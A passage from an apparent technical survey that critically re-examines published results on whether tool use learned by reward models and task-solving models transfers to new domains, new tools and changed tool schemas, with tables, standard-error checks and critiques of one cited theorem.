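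Zhang and colleagues don't report how many answers they sampled per question. Sampling several would reduce the error somewhat, though answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. The scores also don't all fit the same number of verdicts. AgentV-RL's 66.00 percent is exactly 99 out of 150, but Mistral-Small's 63.00 percent would be 94.5 out of 150. Perhaps the researchers left out some models' verdicts because they couldn't read them, which would make the comparison slightly uneven.

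The AgentV-RL paper gives no sample size for LiveCodeBench, but four of the five scores match a whole number of correct answers out of 175. If the test has 175 problems, AgentV-RL leads its base model by 2.7 standard errors and the DeepSeek model by 1.3. The first lead is probably real, but the second could easily be due to chance.

The code result is the better evidence for transfer to a new task with a familiar tool. The verifier had used Python to check calculations and now had to use it to test whether a program worked. This may have required quite different scripts, such as ones that run the program on a small input and compare the output with the expected one. But the base model seems to have judged without Python, so this gain, too, combines the effect of the tool with the effects of everything else that changed.

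### A base model that scored below chance

The HotpotQA verdict is true or false, so random guessing would score 50 percent. The base model scored 40 percent, about two and a half standard errors lower. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did almost as badly, with 61 correct verdicts to the base model's 60.

A simple explanation is that both models accepted nearly every answer and about 40 percent of the answers were correct. Small models may well accept most answers to general-knowledge questions, because a model that lacks the relevant facts can fail to distinguish false answers from true ones. Zhang and colleagues don't report the share of correct answers, so this explanation is a guess. If the share was about 40 percent, a judge that rejected every answer would have scored about 60 percent, and AgentV-RL's 66 percent would be only 1.5 standard errors better.

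The verifier's procedure makes rejection easier. In the final stage, the verifier is instructed to answer false if any step contained an error, and a longer list of steps gives it more chances to find one. When Zhang and colleagues used the verifier to help another model revise its solutions, they also counted a solution as correct only if both the forward and backward passes accepted it. They don't say how they combined the passes on HotpotQA.

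A verifier that rejects more answers is more accurate when most answers are wrong, so some of this gain would be useful in practice. But it would be weak evidence that the verifier had learned to search. Separate accuracies for correct and incorrect answers would show how much of the gain came from rejecting more answers.

### Which models could search

Zhang and colleagues call the untrained language models text-only judges. They don't mention giving these models a search engine when they describe the HotpotQA test, so the models probably judged from memory. Scores on the test rise with model size, from 40 percent at 4 billion parameters to 63 percent for the 24-billion-parameter Mistral-Small, as one would expect if the models relied on facts stored in their weights. Mistral-Small was the worst of the five on code, so it isn't simply the best judge among the untrained models.

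On that reading, the comparison with Mistral-Small is between a small model that could look things up and one six times its size that couldn't, and they did about equally well. That is a good reason for developers to give a small verifier a search engine, whether or not its mathematics training helped it use one.

Zhang and colleagues also do not print the instructions that introduced the search engine. The instructions they do print are for checking a mathematics solution, offer only Python, and forbid Python programs from using the network, so the HotpotQA version must have been different. It might have only listed search as an available tool, or it might have required the verifier to search for every factual claim. In the second case, the decision to search would have come from the prompt.

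The same uncertainty affects the code test. The printed rules forbid the `input()` command, which many competition programs use to read their data. A verifier following those rules would have to rewrite such a program before running it, so the researchers may have changed the rules for code as well.

### Search, procedure or call policy

Search access could explain much of the HotpotQA gain. A small model judging from memory lacks many of the relevant facts, and even a poor search may return them.

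The plan-and-check procedure could also explain part of the result. Zhang and colleagues measured its effect on mathematics by having verifiers pick the best of 128 solutions to each problem. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the base model scored 72.4 percent, AgentV-RL without Python 77.4 percent, and the full version 79.0 percent. On Gaokao2023, a set of Chinese university entrance problems, the three scored 51.9, 55.1 and 57.4 percent. Python therefore accounted for 1.6 of the 6.6 points gained on MATH500 and 2.3 of the 5.5 points gained on Gaokao2023, and the procedure and the training accounted for the rest.

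Some of that remaining gain required no training. When Zhang and colleagues ran the full procedure with an untrained model, it scored up to 2.6 points higher than the base model on Gaokao2023. A comparison of models of different sizes makes it harder to tell how much training added. They describe that comparison as training-free, but its scores for the 4-billion-parameter model exactly match the trained verifier's. The row is probably mislabeled, since a separate chart shows that training improved results.

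The tool probably contributed a larger share of the gain on HotpotQA than on mathematics, because a careful plan helps a model find a faulty step in a proof but can't supply a fact such as a director's date of birth. The mathematics results therefore can't simply be applied to HotpotQA.

The remaining possibility, plausible in a weak form, is that the call policy itself transferred. During training, the verifier learned to break an answer into claims, stop when one needed outside help, write a call, and use the observation in its next step. None of these skills is specific to Python. But the verifier also had to recognize a doubtful fact and turn it into a good query, which it had never practised in this training. Some of that ability may have come from the base model, because Qwen3 models are already trained in general tool calling.

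Two more runs on the same HotpotQA answers would separate most of these explanations:

| Missing run | If it scores near 66% | If it scores near 40% |
|---|---|---|
| AgentV-RL with search switched off | Search added little | The gain depends on search |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B with the same procedure and search | Training added little | The gain depends on training |

Zhang and colleagues report neither run for HotpotQA or LiveCodeBench. They also don't report how often the verifier searched, and the average of 1.6 calls is for Python on mathematics. If the verifier searched for every answer, it would look like policy C in the date-and-sums example, which always calls. They conclude that their "bidirectional, tool-augmented paradigm generalizes to broader reasoning domains". The scores support that conclusion because it is about the whole system. The narrower claim that training with Python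 taught the model when to use a search engine remains untested.

### ARM-Thinker and the tools left out of reinforcement learning

Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-Thinker*, also report that tool use carried over to held-out tasks, but these tasks were held out of only one stage of training. Their reward model judges answers about images and documents. It can crop and enlarge part of an image, fetch pages from a long document, and run 19 small programs that check text for properties such as word count, required keywords or the number of decimal places.

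They started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both images and text, and trained it first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning.

| Type of data | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| General judgments about images | about 40,000 | none |
| Image cropping | about 4,000 | about 20,000 |
| Page retrieval | about 1,000 | about 4,000 |
| Text checks | about 1,000 | none |

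Ding and colleagues write that the model's tool use "generalizes naturally" to instruction-following tasks that were not included in reinforcement learning. *ARM-Thinker* (2026), the supplement to the conference version, gives the same counts and repeats the claim. But the model had already imitated about 1,000 examples from this family of tasks, and the researchers kept tool examples only if the calls had succeeded. The model had therefore already seen the text-checking tools. Ding and colleagues also state that the model learned to call tools without demonstrations, which conflicts with their own description of the imitation stage.

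ARM-Thinker and its base model had to decide whether an answer satisfied a stated constraint on 489 test items. ARM-Thinker was right on 73.8 percent and the base model on 45.4 percent. This gain of 28.4 points is larger than the gains on image details (15.8 points) and long documents (11.3 points), even though ARM-Thinker had reinforcement learning for those tasks and not for this one. The standard error is about 3 points, so the gain isn't due to chance.

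One reason may be that these tools leave the model little to decide, much less than a web search does. There is often a program that matches the constraint and returns "Check result: True" or "Check result: False". Once the model has chosen the right program and entered the right limits, the output practically determines the verdict.

Ding and colleagues also ran the base model and ARM-Thinker with and without tools, so the learned tool benefit can be calculated. Their own benchmark, ARMBench-VL, tests the model as a judge, while in the other three tests the model itself answers questions about images.

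| Test | Base, tools off | Base, tools on | ARM-Thinker, tools off | ARM-Thinker, tools on | Learned tool benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMBench-VL | 46.1% | 44.3% | 59.2% | 64.6% | 7.2 points |
| V* | 75.4% | 50.3% | 82.2% | 86.4% | 29.3 points |
| HR-Bench 4K | 69.1% | 60.1% | 76.6% | 80.1% | 12.5 points |
| HR-Bench 8K | 64.6% | 51.8% | 70.5% | 73.7% | 16.0 points |

In judging, tools raised ARM-Thinker's score from 59.2 to 64.6 but lowered the base model's from 46.1 to 44.3, so the benefit is 7.2 points. It is probably real, since the benchmark has 1,499 items and the standard error is about 2.5 points. Still, ARM-Thinker achieved 13.1 of its 18.5-point gain over the base model without tools. Ding and colleagues describe the tool-free version as comparable to the base model, which understates how much better it judged.

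On V*, the large benefit comes mostly from removing the harm caused by tool access. Having tools available lowered the base model's score by 25.1 points, although the model rarely called them, and raised ARM-Thinker's score by only 4.2 points. Ma and colleagues found the same pattern in their image models.

The tool-off scores for ARMBench-VL are averages over its three kinds of task, so there is no separate figure for the text checks. Tools raised ARM-Thinker's average by 5.4 points, or 16.2 points summed over the three kinds. If tools didn't lower its accuracy on images or documents, the text checks added at most 16.2 points to its instruction-following score, and at least 12 of the 28.4 points it gained there would have appeared without any tool. The transfer that Ding and colleagues report is therefore partly an improvement in judging.

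### A reward that favours calling

ARM-Thinker's training also makes it hard to credit the model with knowing when to call. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, it earned a bonus for any reasonable attempt to use a tool. In the second, a correct answer earned

R_f + R_a without a successful tool call, and R_f + R_a + R_succ with one,

where R_f rewards the format, R_a the correct answer and R_succ the successful call. A wrong answer still earned R_try if the model had tried a tool. Ding and colleagues describe R_succ as a reward for calls that contribute to a correct answer, but the formula requires only that the call succeed and the answer be correct. A pointless crop of an image earns the bonus if the model then answers correctly. As with OpenReward, the cost c in the ideal rule is effectively negative.

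They compared this reward with two others. When they rewarded only accuracy and format, the model made about 0.7 calls per item and reached 77.5 percent accuracy. With a constant bonus for calling, it made about 1.15 calls and reached 78.5 percent. Their own reward gave the highest accuracy, with about 1.12 calls. They treat the levelling-off of the call count as the key evidence that the model learned to call tools according to their usefulness. But a stable average would fit equally well with a model that calls once on nearly every item, and the call count under their reward hardly differs from the count under the constant bonus.

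Researchers could run a cleaner test by removing some of the same 19 text checks from both stages of training, for example everything that counts sentences, and adding them back only for evaluation. The model would then have to choose the new program from its description. If the test also included constraints that the model can easily check by reading, the model's calls would show whether it was estimating the benefit of calling a program or just matching each constraint to one.

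### Themis on other benchmarks

Most specialist verifiers are tested only with tools they used in training. In *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier to search a collection of medical texts, then evaluated it on four sets of medical questions. Good results on those sets show that it can handle new questions within medicine. Giving it a collection of legal texts to search and a set of legal answers to check would test whether its searching works outside medicine.

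You et al. report a new out-of-domain result for Themis, which learned to call seven tools by imitation. On three benchmarks of answer pairs, it did hardly better than guessing, scoring 52.0 percent on RewardBench, 50.2 percent on RM-Bench and 51.1 percent on JudgeBench. Within RewardBench, Themis scored 82.7 percent on ordinary chat but only 37.1 percent on the reasoning part, which consists of mathematics and code, where its calculator and code interpreter should have been most useful.

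These scores are much worse than the modest gains Li and colleagues reported on TruthfulQA would suggest. They don't show how much the tool-calling policy is to blame, because Themis's base model, Vicuna-7B, is old and weak, and the comparison doesn't include that model or report how many calls Themis made. Themis may have called the wrong tools, or called the right ones and misread the results. Either way, suitable tools and thousands of examples of their use didn't make it a reliable judge of unfamiliar mathematics and code.

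## Evidence from task-solving models on new subjects

Researchers have tested transfer more fully in task-solving models than in reward models. Some trained a model on one subject, tested it on several others and reported the scores, which Xu and colleagues didn't do for their single-domain versions of TIR-Judge. The closest match among reward models is AgentV-RL, the verifier trained on mathematics and tested on code and general knowledge. The evidence from task-solving models is indirect, because they call a tool to find an answer, while a reward model calls one to check an answer it has been given.

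### Finding an answer and testing one

Suppose the task is to find two prime numbers whose product is 8,633. A small model solving it should probably call Python, because finding the factors by hand takes many divisions. A reward model given the answer "89 and 97" only has to do one multiplication and confirm that two small numbers are prime, which it may manage without a tool.

A reward model may also need a tool call where the task-solving model doesn't, because it has to judge whatever claims the answer makes. A model writing a short history of a town can leave out the founding date if it is uncertain of it. But if the answer includes a date, the reward model has to look it up or risk accepting an error.

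A tool call can also improve accuracy more when a model solves problems than when it judges answers. On a hard problem, a task-solving model's chance of success without a tool, p0, may be close to zero, so a call can add almost 100 percentage points. A reward model choosing between two answers is right half the time by guessing, so a call can add at most 50 points unless the model judges worse than chance. A model that learned the value of calls by solving problems could therefore overestimate their value when it judges. Other skills, such as writing code that runs and reading its output, are much the same in both roles.

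### A Python agent trained only on mathematics

In a 2025 study, researchers used reinforcement learning to train models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters to solve problems with a Python interpreter. All the training problems were mathematical. They then tested the models, without further training, on four mathematics benchmarks and three broader ones: GPQA (graduate-level physics, chemistry and biology), TheoremQA (problems that apply theorems from mathematics and science) and a held-out part of WebInstruct, which covers many subjects.

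The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.2 percent on the broader benchmarks, and the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 62.0 percent. On WebInstruct, the researchers reported 82.3 percent in physics, 80.8 percent in both biology and philosophy, and 79.2 percent in business. They concluded that the model had learned "abstract tool-use strategies" instead of memorizing domain knowledge.

The model did about as well in philosophy as in physics, even though Python can help with many physics problems but few philosophy questions. This is a reason to doubt that the interpreter contributed much. It isn't proof, because the subjects may differ in difficulty, but most of the philosophy score must have come from what the model could do without the interpreter.

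The researchers credited the transfer to three parts of the method. A standard interface gave every tool call the same structure, and the model also submitted its final answer as a call. A two-part reward covered the answer and the format of the output. A prompt template used tags to separate reasoning, calls and tool output. The researchers removed each part in turn and trained again on mathematics alone. The table gives the accuracy of the smaller model, then the larger one. AIME is a mathematics competition for high-school students.

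| Version | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.5% / 71.3% | 36.7% / 56.7% | 73.6% / 82.3% |
| Without the standard interface | 39.7% / 62.4% | 25.6% / 43.4% | 64.9% / 72.1% |
| Without the two-part reward | 37.5% / 57.2% | 23.5% / 42.0% | 60.2% / 68.9% |
| Without the prompt template | 37.5% / 60.8% | 26.3% / 44.9% | 61.4% / 70.5% |

Removing one of the three parts lowered accuracy by 8.7 to 13.4 points on WebInstruct and by 8.9 to 14.7 points on AIME. These figures don't support the researchers' claim that removing a part did particular damage to generalization across domains. The three parts seem to make the model better at using Python in general, which helps about as much on new subjects as on the old one.

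Some of the paper's numbers also conflict. The text reports that the two-part reward adds 10.2 points on WebInstruct, but the table shows 13.4, and 10.2 is the number of points the larger model loses without the standard interface. The text also lists the smaller model's score on AIME 2025 as 47.8 percent, eleven points higher than the table does.

The study's figures on tool use come from training. The share of correctly formatted output rose from 0.3 to 1.0, and the average turns per problem from 1.6 to 4. A model that had already learned to follow instructions started with better formatting and settled at fewer turns. The final answer was itself a tool call, so four turns don't necessarily mean four uses of Python. Since the training problems were all mathematical, these averages don't show how often the model called Python on a philosophy question, or whether it did so when a calculation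 would help.

### Two calls outside mathematics

In one of the study's printed examples, the model has to work out how much a company borrowed if it repays the loan with a single payment of $4.6 million after two years at 10 percent interest. The model used Python once to divide the payment by 1.2, for simple interest, and again to divide it by 1.21, for compound interest. It then decided in words that compound interest was the usual assumption. This is a mathematics problem in a business setting, and a model that had only memorized to run Python whenever a question contains numbers would have made the same calls.

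In another example, a tool call failed to catch a mistake. The chemistry task was to find the equilibrium pressure of nitric oxide, given the pressures of three gases in torr and an equilibrium constant, K_p, of 0.060. The model put the pressures into the formula without converting them, solved the resulting equation with Python and got 37.2 torr. It then ran a check, which returned 0.060, and declared its solution correct. But K_p conventionally assumes pressures in atmospheres. With the units converted, the reaction runs in the opposite direction and the answer is about 265 torr.

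The check repeated the model's own formula, so it could only confirm the arithmetic. A reward model that learned to check this way would rerun the calculation and approve the wrong answer. A useful tool call for a judge would set up the problem again from the question, with the units converted.

The study also does not show how much of the accuracy depended on tool calls, because none of its ablations removes the interpreter. Training with tools can improve a model's unaided reasoning. *AdaTIR* (2026) reports that a model trained to use tools on mathematics beat its baselines by 4.8 percent on AIME 2024 with tools disabled. The mathematics-only study tested only one type of tool, as its researchers acknowledge, whereas *MENTOR* (2025) gave a mathematics-trained agent search tools it had never used.

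### Training on one visual domain at a time

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenVisTool*, made a more informative comparison, using models that answer questions about images. The models could crop, rotate or draw on an image, pick out colours and shapes, and run programs. The tasks came from five domains: reading charts, reading tables, finding the right place to click on a screenshot, finding small details in large pictures, and rebuilding a web page from pictures of it.

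A stronger model, Qwen3.5-Plus, wrote the training examples. Xiang and colleagues kept an example only if its answer was correct and its tool calls were useful. To measure usefulness, they showed the calls and observations to Qwen3.5-9B, without the stronger model's reasoning or answer, and required its success rate over four attempts to rise by at least 25 percentage points. This nearly measures each example's checking benefit, though for one fixed model. The final set has 42,048 examples with an average of seven calls. Every example contains at least one call, so the data, like Themis's, include no cases where the right decision is to make no call.

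They then trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on one domain each and tested every copy, with tools, on all five domains. Each row below shows one copy's scores, with the score for its training domain in bold. The web-page scores measure visual similarity from 0 to 100, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

| Training data | Charts | Screenshots | Tables | Small details | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
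| None, tools off | 34.6 | 27.1 | 29.0 | 35.6 | 40.1 |
| None, tools on | 28.4 | 24.8 | 26.8 | 38.7 | 42.0 |
| Charts | **46.6** | 22.2 | 37.1 | 44.3 | 36.5 |
| Screenshots | 41.4 | **36.3** | 38.7 | 52.8 | 39.1 |
| Tables | 45.7 | 20.5 | **38.9** | 45.8 | 39.2 |
| Small details | 45.7 | 23.3 | 40.9 | **57.3** | 21.6 |
| Web pages | 41.6 | 18.2 | 38.5 | 42.2 | **44.6** |
| All five | **49.3** | **31.6** | **43.1** | **59.4** | **45.5** |

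Transfer depended almost entirely on the test domain. Models trained on any other domain did better than the untrained model, with or without tools, on charts, tables and small details, but did worse on screenshots and web pages.

The gains are large, and some seem to depend little on the content of the training domain. The copy trained on small details, with only 1,941 examples, scored higher on tables than the copy trained on tables. Some of the losses are too small to interpret individually. The screenshot test has 117 items, so a score near 25 percent has a standard error of 2 to 4 points, depending on how much the four runs per item agree. But the copy trained on small details lost 20.4 points on web pages, about half of the untrained model's score.

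Xiang and colleagues attribute that loss to a clash of strategies. Repeatedly cropping small regions helps in a search for details, but rebuilding a page requires a view of the whole. If they are right, the copy applied a memorized call pattern in a domain where it did harm. Training on questions with short answers may also have reduced the copy's ability to write long web pages. Running the same copy with its tools off would help separate the two explanations, since the loss should mostly disappear if the cropping caused it.

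The low screenshot scores may have little to do with gathering evidence. The model has to answer with a click at exact coordinates, in a format that only the screenshot examples teach, so a copy trained on charts might find the right button but give its coordinates incorrectly.

### Gathering evidence or repeating a habit

Xiang and colleagues conclude that tool use transfers as "a domain-general meta-skill", and that good training data teach a model when and how to acquire visual evidence. The best support for this comes from an experiment in which they gave the untrained Qwen3.5-9B the tool calls and observations from a model trained on all five domains, without that model's reasoning or answers. On two benchmarks from outside the training domains, the untrained model's score rose from 32.7 to 37.7 (Agentic-MME) and from 30.1 to 38.1 (VTC-Bench). The trained model scored 41.6 and 41.4.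 Seeing only the calls and their results therefore closed more than half of the gap between the two models on each benchmark.

The replay has a weakness, because a call can contain the answer. If the trained model draws a box around a button, the coordinates in the call give its estimate of the button's location. If it writes a web page to a file, the call contains the page. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the trained model's better visual perception rather than from well-chosen observations. Replaying the untrained model's own calls would have provided a baseline, but Xiang and colleagues don't report one.

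Another copy, trained on the same questions but with solutions that used no tools, scored lower than every version trained with tools, so the tools probably contribute something. But part of the improvement doesn't depend on them, because training on all five domains also raised Qwen3.5-9B's scores with tools disabled, from 61.2 to 66.9 percent on ChartMuseum, a set of chart questions, and from 82.1 to 88.5 percent on a set of table questions. The single-domain copies have no scores with tools disabled, so we can't calculate how much they gained from learning to use tools.

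Xiang and colleagues also argue that their data do more than encourage tool-calling patterns specific to each domain, which is harder to confirm. Qwen3.5-Plus wrote the training examples from separate instructions for each domain, such as cropping to a relevant cell in a table or drawing a guide line to read a value off a chart's axis. The examples therefore contain domain patterns by design. In all three domains where transfer succeeded, enlarging part of an image and reading it carefully helps, so a habit of cropping would produce most of the same gains.

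The tests also give a model little opportunity to show that it can refrain from calling tools. Xiang and colleagues kept only the chart and table items on which tools had raised the score of at least one strong model by 40 points or more, which left 110 of 2,162 chart items and 126 of 5,522 table items. A model that always calls a tool is usually right to do so on these items.

Training on all five domains gave the best score on four of them, and Xiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to match its strategy to the image. But the result would be explained equally well if the model had learned a separate rule for each domain, as with TIR-Judge's full mixture. The cross-domain scores are more useful as a warning for reward models. A verifier trained only to recalculate numbers might check every figure in an essay and miss that the essay doesn't answer the question.

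The choice of training domain may matter as well as the number of domains. Among the single-domain copies, the one trained on screenshots had the highest average, 41.7, though the domains had different numbers of examples. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* found that good results in unseen domains correlated strongly with two properties of the training environment: how much information the agent has to process at each step and how much planning the task requires.

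### Twenty image questions and a 29.3-point gain

One of the largest reported transfer gains comes from *Visual Agentic Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2025). Its system, Visual-ARFT, learned to search the web through reinforcement learning on only 20 multi-step questions about images. The reward scored the format, the final answer and how close each search query was in meaning to a reference query, so it trained the model more directly in what to search for than in whether to search.

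Liu and colleagues then tested the model on four sets of text-only questions that also require several facts. They measured F1, which scores the word overlap between an answer and a reference answer from 0 to 100. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 48.5, compared with 19.2 for its base model. They present this 29.3-point gain as strong generalization.

The base model answered these questions without search. A simple retrieval baseline, which gave the base model some retrieved text, averaged 27.7 across its four printed scores (the paper prints 19.8, which doesn't match them). Visual-ARFT leads this baseline by 20.8 points, so ordinary access to outside text could account for 8.5 points of its 29.3-point lead over the base model. The comparison doesn't include the untrained model using the same search engine over several steps. Training on twenty questions can hardly teach a model to search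 from scratch, so it probably brought out an ability the base model already had.

The questions were new in that they had no images. But the search tool was familiar, and nearly all the questions were the kind that searching helps answer, so a model that had learned to search every time would do well on them.

### A theorem about tools and transfer

Adams, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM*, offer a mathematical explanation of this gain. They describe a tool-using model as a process that moves between three types of state: writing text, calling a tool and reading the tool's output. The process has a fixed set of tools, a reward between 0 and R_max, and a maximum tool-call depth, D_max. They formally define depth as the number of calls nested inside one another, but in the proof and discussion they use it to mean the number of calls made one after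 another, with a limit of three for Visual-ARFT's searches.

Theorem 3 concerns a model trained on n questions from a source distribution D_S and tested on a target distribution D_T. V_S and V_T are its expected rewards on the two, and G is the number of answers sampled per question in training. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|V_T − V_S| ≤ R_max √(2 KL(D_T ‖ D_S) / n) + R_max D_max √(d_eff log(n/δ) / n) + 2 R_max D_max / √G.

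KL(D_T ‖ D_S) measures how far the target distribution differs from the source. It is zero if the two are the same and infinite if the target contains questions that the source could never produce. The effective dimension, d_eff, is Tr(H_S⁻¹ H_T), where H_S and H_T describe how sensitive the model's outputs are to its parameters on source and target questions.

The argument for limiting calls assumes that tools are deterministic, meaning that they always return the same output for the same input. The model then has nothing to learn about a tool's internal work, and each call adds only one more stretch of text for the model to write after reading the output. The complexities of these stretches add up instead of multiplying, so the second term grows in proportion to D_max. A model limited to three calls has fewer stretches to learn than one allowed thirty, so its behaviour on a small training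 set should better predict its behaviour on new questions. The assumption is reasonable for a calculator but not for web search, because search results change over time.

### New samples or a new distribution

The proof starts from a standard PAC-Bayes bound on the difference between a model's average loss on its n training samples and its expected loss on new samples from the same distribution. The bound covers new image questions of the kind Visual-ARFT trained on, but not a switch to text.

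The term with KL(D_T ‖ D_S) is meant to cover the switch from D_S to D_T. In the proof sketch, Adams and colleagues correctly bound the difference by R_max √(2 KL(D_T ‖ D_S)). In the full proof and the theorem, they divide the expression under the root by n without justification. More training questions can improve an estimate of V_S, but they don't bring the two distributions closer.

The division makes the theorem false. Suppose a model always answers 90% of the source questions correctly and can never answer the other 10%, and the target consists only of that 10%. With a maximum reward of 1, V_S is 0.9 and V_T is 0. The KL term is log 10, and d_eff is at most ten times the number of parameters, so all three parts of the bound shrink towards zero as n and G grow, while the real gap stays at 0.9.

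Even if the theorem were true, it would give no information about Visual-ARFT. The training questions all had images, so text-only questions had zero probability under D_S and the KL term is infinite. Adams and colleagues argue that the term is small because both kinds of question require the same pattern of searching, but the term is calculated from the distributions of questions, not search patterns. With D_max = 3 and the eight sampled answers that Liu and colleagues used, the last term alone is 2 × 3/√8 = 2.1 times the maximum reward. The gap between two expected rewards can't exceed the maximum reward, so the bound would hold for any result.

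Another problem is that the theorem bounds V_T − V_S, the difference between one model's results on two sets of questions, while the 29.3 points are an improvement over the base model on the target questions. A small gap does not show that a model has improved, since a model that fails every question in both sets has a gap of zero.

Adams and colleagues report experiments that seem to confirm the bound. In a simulation, the gap between source and target fell from 0.067 with one call to 0.037 with three, and the predicted gap fell from 0.093 to 0.062. But with their own values of d_eff, the formula's second term roughly doubles between one call and three and its third term triples, so the predictions can't come from the theorem with everything else held fixed.

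Adams and colleagues use incorrect scores in their comparison with Visual-ARFT. They list F1 gains of 29.3 points on 2WikiMultihopQA and 25.9 on HotpotQA, but Liu and colleagues report 35.2 and 22.7. The 29.3 is the average F1 gain over all four question sets, and the 25.9 is the average gain on a different measure, the share of answers that match the reference exactly. Adams and colleagues also calculate the gaps from a score on an image-editing benchmark, although the text questions test searching. If the gaps are calculated from Liu and colleagues' scores on their own image-search benchmark instead, they are 0.7 points on 2WikiMultihopQA and 15.8 on HotpotQA, where the supposed upper limit was 3.7.

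## Evidence from task-solving models on unfamiliar tools and changed interfaces

Most of the experiments on new subjects did not change the tools. Other experiments have tested task-solving models with renamed tools or restructured arguments, with new tools described only in the prompt, and with output that is missing or in another format. The models can often handle new names and can use many new tools from a description, but they have more difficulty with unfamiliar calling procedures and faulty output. Few of the tests measure whether a call was worth making.

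### One search function with two interfaces

Suppose a reward model learned to check facts with a function called `search`. It is judging an answer which states that the George Washington Bridge opened in 1933, and it is unsure of the year. With the tool from its training, it would write:

`search(query="George Washington Bridge opening year", max_results=3)`

The developer then replaces this function with one that searches the same documents in the same way but expects a different call:

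`find_documents(request={"text": "George Washington Bridge opening year", "limit": 3})`

| Decision | What should stay the same | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to call | The model still searches | Nothing |
| Which tool | It picks the function that searches documents | The name it writes |
| What input | The words of the query and the number of results | The field names and the nesting |

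The model is as unsure as before and the search is as useful, so checking would help as much as before. If the model still writes the old `search(...)` call, the decision to call has transferred and only the format is wrong. If the new function searched only court records, it would be a new tool, and the model should stop calling it for questions about bridges.

### Renamed tools and rewritten schemas

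A tool's schema is the formal description of its name, arguments and argument types. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) rewrote the schemas of a simulated environment in 31 ways that left the possible actions unchanged. They tested nine open models on the same 2,748 tasks with every version. Most models did about as well as before when the researchers nested a tool's arguments, reordered them, removed the descriptions or added a prefix to the tool's name. Meaningless names clearly hurt only the smallest Qwen2.5 model.

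Larger changes reduced success more. Merging all the functions of a domain into one tool lowered it by a median of 19 points. Qwen3 models and the smaller Qwen2.5 models often chose the right action but failed because they called it by its original name, which no longer worked.

Liu, Tan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B either on the original schema alone or on a rotation of seven versions. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. In the "several steps" version, the model must open a transaction, enter the arguments one at a time and commit. In the "look up first" version, it must look up a tool's argument names before using it.

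| Schema in the test | Untrained | Imitation, original only | Imitation, seven versions | Reinforcement learning, original only | Reinforcement learning, seven versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77 | 79 | 69 | 82 | 81 |
| Nested arguments | 77 | 79 | 69 | 83 | 81 |
| One merged tool | 36 | 47 | 70 | 47 | 79 |
| Several steps | 28 | 18 | 51 | 30 | 62 |
| Look up first | 7 | 2 | 74 | 13 | 75 |

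More practice with the original tools hardly helped with the two multi-step procedures, and reinforcement learning mostly improved performance on the versions included in its training. In a further imitation experiment, the gains carried over to new combinations of practised changes but not to new kinds of change. Adding a sentence to the prompt to explain the calling convention, without any training, raised the "look up first" score from 7 to 52 percent and the merged-tool score from 36 to 64 percent. Every task required at least one action, so the study doesn't test the decision to make no call.

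Other experiments found that names matter more. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) reports that small models choose tools mainly by name, even when descriptions are available. *Live API-Bench* (2025) replaced each function name with "func" and a number, which slightly lowered scores on one dataset and caused severe failures on two others. The effect of renaming tools on a model's performance probably depends on the model's size and on how clearly the descriptions distinguish the tools.

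A changed schema can also require different argument values, for example when a tool switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) used 400 requests with this and similar changes to test a method for making models attend to the current schema. The method reduced tool-choice errors by 14 to 16 points and badly formed calls by about 9, but wrong values by less than 1. A reward model could therefore call the right tool in the right format and still check the wrong number.

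### Imitation and misleading names

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by imitation or by reinforcement learning on simple map queries and calculations. In one test, a tool kept its familiar name but had a new description that prohibited its use. In another, the tools had random names such as "Tool_2A3D". The model trained by imitation often called the wrong tool in both tests. The model trained by reinforcement learning made fewer errors, though it also became less robust as training went on.

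After 800 steps of imitation, the model's accuracy was 50.4 points lower on the forbidden-tool test than on ordinary tasks, while the untrained model's was 29.8 points lower. Imitation didn't necessarily cause all of the increase in this gap, because the untrained model may have had less accuracy to lose. Adding altered examples to the imitation data reduced the gap to 4.1 points.

Training on those altered examples mostly fixed the failure they resembled. Training with reworded tool names and descriptions alone reduced the forbidden-tool drop to 14.9 points, but the model gave up on only 2.1 percent of tasks that a broken tool had made impossible. Training with broken tools alone raised that figure to 99.2 percent but left the forbidden-tool drop at 38.9 points. Lv and colleagues found much the same limit as Liu, Tan and colleagues, although the two groups used quite different changes.

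### New tools described in the prompt

*ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) compared imitation with reinforcement learning on the same 4,000 examples. Each example describes tools and gives the correct response. The reward is up to 1 point for format, plus between −3 and 3 points for how closely the tool names, argument names and argument values match the correct calls.

A quarter of the training examples have random tool and argument names, so training already included new names. The idea of randomizing names comes from *Hammer* (2024), which warns that a model may pick a function because its name is familiar from training, even if the function now does something else.

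The main test was the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark of tool calls. In some of its items, none of the available tools suits the request, so the right response is to make no call. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Overall: untrained | Overall: imitation | Overall: reinforcement learning | No suitable tool: untrained | No suitable tool: imitation | No suitable tool: reinforcement learning |
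|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.4 | 40.7 | 46.2 | 82.5 | 71.3 | 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.0 | 42.0 | 53.0 | 56.0 | 75.1 | 84.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0 | 36.5 | 58.4 | 62.7 | 72.3 | 76.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.1 | 44.2 | 44.1 | 66.1 | 78.3 | 62.2 |

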